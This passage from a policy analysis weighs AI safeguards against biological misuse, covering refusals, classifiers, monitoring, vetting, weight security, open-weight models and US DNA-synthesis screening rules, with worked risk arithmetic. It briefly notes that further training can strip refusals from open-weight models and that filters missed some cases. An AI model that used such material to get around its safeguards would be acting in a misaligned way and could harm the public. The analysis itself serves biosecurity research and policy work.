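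The first argument needs tests of what people can do with the model when its safeguards are off, but these tests don't show whether a filter works. The second argument needs evidence of how often the safeguards stop people seriously trying to misuse the model, how soon the developer notices a failure, and whether anyone could steal the model. A trial of a chatbot that refuses some requests, such as RAND's early planning trial, mixes the two kinds of evidence. If participants do badly, the model may be weak or its refusals may be effective, and only the model's weakness would still offer protection if it were stolen.

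The second argument also goes out of date faster. A developer may change its filters, launch a new product or admit new customers without changing the model, and each of these can affect how much misuse gets through.

### What the safeguards do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function. The table covers the main safeguards that developers rely on and adds protection of model weights (a trained model's parameters), which the taxonomy leaves out.

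| Safeguard | What it does | What a developer would need to show | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The model declines dangerous requests reliably | It also declines some harmless ones |
| Classifiers | Separate software checks requests and answers, and blocks dangerous ones | How many dangerous and harmless exchanges it blocks | Interrupted work and slower replies |
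| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns in a user's activity over time | How much misuse they find, and how soon | Less privacy, and suspicion of ordinary research |
| Vetted access | The developer reserves some abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has checked | The checks keep out people who intend harm | Delay, and exclusion of some real scientists |
| Protection of model weights | Security measures keep outsiders and staff from copying the model | Likely thieves would fail | Little for users, but slower work inside the company |

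In July 2025, all the Forum's member companies included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in their safety frameworks. Only some included specially trained classifiers or long-term monitoring of accounts. The Forum then listed identity checks as experimental or proposed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all run vetting programmes.

Developers can also try to limit what a model knows, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. If this works, it supports the first argument, because the model can't help with misuse even without other safeguards. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that vaccine research uses much of the same knowledge, and that a model may infer some of the missing information from harmless material.

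Fewer safeguards are available for biological AI models. Access controls are common and data filtering is becoming more common, but in 2025 refusals and automated monitoring were still theoretical. One difficulty is deciding which outputs are dangerous when they are biological sequences rather than text. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends filters for biological design tools, among other measures.

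### How much misuse do they stop?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of biological misuse that safeguards stop. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend a best combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure how well they resist determined users.

A developer can't tell from its own records alone how much its safeguards reduce the risk, because it can count the dangerous requests it blocked but not the ones it missed. A filter that blocked 1,000 dangerous requests caught about 99% of all such requests if it missed ten, but only half if it missed 1,000.

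Deliberate tests avoid this problem, since the testers know how many attempts they made. If they make 100 attempts and get useful help in five, the measured stopping rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. That interval reflects only the small number of attempts, not the possibility that real attackers are more patient than the testers or know more biology.

The indirect evidence on how much safeguards reduce the risk is limited. Refusals hindered few of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, and Anthropic's filter had little effect in three of the company's five published cases, though it wasn't built to stop professionals. The experts forecast that safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk, but that figure also includes the effect of checks on DNA orders.

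### From a stopping rate to residual risk

Take an invented case in which AI multiplies the risk of an attack by 5 and safeguards stop 90% of the misuse. It is tempting to multiply 5 by 10% and get 0.5, but this would mean that releasing the model had halved the original risk. People whom the safeguards stop can still try without AI, as they could before. The safeguards reduce only the part that AI added:

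remaining multiplier = 1 + (multiplier without safeguards − 1) × share of misuse not stopped

This gives 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. If the expected toll without AI were 1,000 deaths a year, it would be 5,000 with an unprotected model and 1,400 with a protected one. The safeguards would remove 90% of the 4,000 added deaths, leaving 400 a year as the residual risk from AI.

Developers usually combine several safeguards. The benefit of a second one depends on whether it catches what the first one misses.

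| Safeguards | Misuse stopped | Remaining multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5 |
| One layer that stops 90% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Two 90% layers that fail independently | 99% | 1.04 |
| Two layers, where the second stops half of what the first misses | 95% | 1.2 |
| Two 90% layers that always fail together | 90% | 1.4 |

If the layers fail independently, 10% of the misuse passes the first and 10% of that passes the second, which leaves 1%. In the last row, the second layer adds nothing, even though it would stop 90% of misuse by itself. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably share some blind spots. A filter on conversations has less in common with a check on purchases of laboratory supplies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layers that fail independently for this reason. An assessor who wants to claim that the layers stop 99% of misuse would have to test them together,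 since testing each layer separately can't show how often both layers fail on the same attempt.

The stopping rate also has to reflect the share of the risk that safeguards remove, not just the share of people they stop. In the earlier comparison of attackers, 20 willing novices added 0.02 expected successful attacks and an average of 0.4 willing experts added 0.04. Safeguards that stopped 95% of the novices and none of the experts would stop 93% of the people but remove only about a third of the added risk. This could easily happen with vetted access, which places fewer restrictions on qualified experts.

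### Open-weight models and the wider ecosystem

Developers run classifiers, account monitoring and vetting on their own computers, so a model that anyone can download lacks these safeguards unless the person running it adds them. Refusals are part of the model itself, but OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that further training can remove them. A developer therefore can't rely on deployment safeguards when it estimates the risk from an open-weight model. It has to show that, even without them, the model couldn't help enough with biological misuse to pose a serious risk, or argue that the model adds little risk because similar ones are already available.

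A stolen model raises the same problem. The other safeguards on a closed model depend on keeping its weights secure, even though weight security doesn't itself block harmful requests.

Open-weight models also change how much a closed model's safeguards reduce risk worldwide. The next table keeps the multiplier of 5 and the 90% stopping rate, and changes only what happens to the people the safeguards stop.

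| What the stopped users do | Multiplier for the whole ecosystem |
|---|---|
| Continue without AI | 1.4 |
| All use a weaker unprotected model, which multiplies risk by 2 | 2.3 |
| Half use an unprotected model as capable as the first | 3.2 |
| All use an unprotected model as capable as the first | 5 |

The closed model's developer could truthfully report the same 90% stopping rate in every row. Its product would be no more dangerous in the last row than in the first, but its safeguards would no longer reduce the total. An average across models can also mislead. If nine models out of ten have excellent safeguards, those safeguards may still stop far less than 90% of misuse, because the tenth model may attract far more than a tenth of it.

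The Frontier Model Forum expects that as models become cheaper to train, more developers will reach the same level of ability, some without safeguards. On this view, a company's safeguards mainly delay the increase in risk. If an equally capable model without safeguards appears a year later, the company's safeguards have kept the multiplier at 1.4 instead of 5 for that year. This could prevent many deaths, and governments could use the year to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

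Since version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic intends to carry out the plans regardless of what other companies do, while the recommendations are measures that it thinks the whole industry would need. The much stronger protection against theft at CB-2, for example, is only a recommendation.

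The separation is realistic, because no single company can lower the multiplier in the last row of the table. But Anthropic could then carry out its own plan in full and still fall short of what it considers adequate for the industry. If every other developer reasoned the same way, nobody would adopt the stronger measures. A risk report should therefore state whether the safeguards it credits meet the company's own plan, its recommendations for the industry, or both.

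### RAND's nine measures

The nine-part strategy that RAND published in August 2026 mostly concerns the wider ecosystem. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes its measures, which would manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. RAND started the work on its own initiative and paid for it from its investment fund and unrestricted gifts (RAND, *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress*, 2026), so no AI company commissioned it.

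Some of the proposals affect biologists more than AI companies. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so lead author Steph Guerra is more worried about open tools and datasets from universities and research institutes. She proposes tiered access that would reserve the datasets most vulnerable to misuse for legitimate scientists. RAND also treats preparing for outbreaks as a deterrent. A state that expects its target to contain an epidemic quickly has less to gain from starting one. This would hardly discourage a group that wants chaos for its own sake.

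RAND says defenders also need to share what they notice. A company that sees only one model's conversations, or one supplier's orders, may have just an ambiguous sign. Homeland Security Newswire reports RAND's view that analysing such signs together can reveal a pattern, but that this would require a central system no organisation can provide alone.

Pooling warnings from several organisations could help investigators decide where to look, but it wouldn't justify automatic punishment. Suppose a legitimate customer has a 5% chance of looking suspicious to any one organisation, and an attacker has a 50% chance. One warning then raises the odds that a customer is an attacker tenfold, and three independent warnings raise them 1,000-fold. But if only one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, about 99% of those with three warnings are still innocent. The warnings would also be less independent than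 this assumes, because a vaccine researcher who looks suspicious to one organisation will often look suspicious to the others.

Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", and RAND wants governments to invest before the threat becomes undeniable. Acting early makes sense because several of the measures need new institutions or laws. But nobody seems to have tested the nine measures together, so assessors can't yet say how much of the risk they would remove.

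### Checks on DNA orders

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and some make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening an order means checking whether it contains a sequence linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

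- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. A researcher can lose their funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution.

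These duties haven't taken effect yet. Researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health must comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA and RNA and by 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes. Older requirements apply until then.

The new US rules on synthetic DNA change how screening is verified more than whether it is required. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but NIST will now test both them and screening software. Drew Endy, the Stanford synthetic biologist, considers this real progress. The previous framework, issued in 2024, already made screening a condition of federal research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page). 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, therefore somewhat overstates the change by describing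 it as a move from voluntary norms to a binding requirement.

Unlike a chatbot's safeguards, checks on orders also affect attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all. With chatbot safeguards alone, the multiplier in the invented case falls to 1.4 and can't go below 1. If checks on orders then stopped half of all attempts, with or without AI, the multiplier would fall to 0.7, which is lower than the risk before AI. The true effect would be smaller, because not every attempt depends on an order that somebody screens.

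The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that it encourages screening of all orders but has no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers with both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes. It is also a US policy, though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), written before the policy's release, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the US market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

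Screening software is also imperfect. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools and found that when they disagreed about a sequence, usually one tool or another differed from the rest. It attributes these disagreements to differences in method or in how the tools defined a sequence of concern. A common definition from NIST could remove some of them. The software also needs regular updates. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a 2025 study found a flaw that screening companies fixed before the study was published.

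*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target refers only to the companies that screen, meeting both could mean that only 72% of all companies screen well. That would still be useful, and the share of orders screened well could be much higher if those companies included the largest suppliers.

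### What legitimate research loses, and who should pay

Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about biology has a legitimate reason, so even an accurate filter mostly stops legitimate users. Suppose ten out of a million users intend harm. A filter that stops 90% of them and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would stop nine attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users. If 80% of legitimate users passed vetting and were exempted from the filter, it would still wrongly stop about 2,000, probably including many students and scientists without a well-known employer.

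A blocked question may delay a scientist by a few minutes, but losing access to a whole ability could set back their research much more. Owens reports that Anthropic doesn't offer protein design and some other research abilities for general use in its most capable model, although designing proteins is an important step in developing drugs. Developers could also train a model on false information about dangerous procedures, or have it give worse answers to users who seem suspicious. Frontier Model Forum warns that both of these experimental safeguards could mislead legitimate researchers, who would have no reason to doubt the answers.

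DNA screening also takes work and money. Esvelt expects the new policy to place a heavy burden on institutions' biosafety officers, according to 王. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the cost of developing screening tools among the barriers to adoption by suppliers, and proposes shared software as a partial solution. Sharing helps small suppliers most, because much of the cost is fixed. If a screening system cost $2 million a year, it would add $2 to each order for a supplier with a million orders a year and $200 for one with 10,000.

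There is a good argument for making suppliers pay for screening. They handle the orders and can pass the cost on to customers, who benefit from public trust in the trade. But a firm that screens voluntarily must compete with firms that don't, as the policy's preamble acknowledges. This helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. In June 2026, leaders of DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asks legislators to cover equipment as well as orders.

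The AI executives were asking for a rule whose direct costs would fall mostly on another industry. That doesn't make it a bad rule, and suppliers wanted it too. But if AI increases the need for screening, AI companies have some responsibility to help pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to help fund Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab in this way. A levy on AI developers would be harder to design, because its designers would have to decide how much a university or the maker of a free open-weight model should owe.

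Taxpayers are the other obvious source of money, because everyone benefits when an epidemic is prevented. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins would spend more public money on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. The new policy also relies on public money, but NTI points out that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy says NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. If it doesn't, researchers could face penalties for buying from uncertified suppliers before NIST has verified enough screening software for suppliers to get certified.
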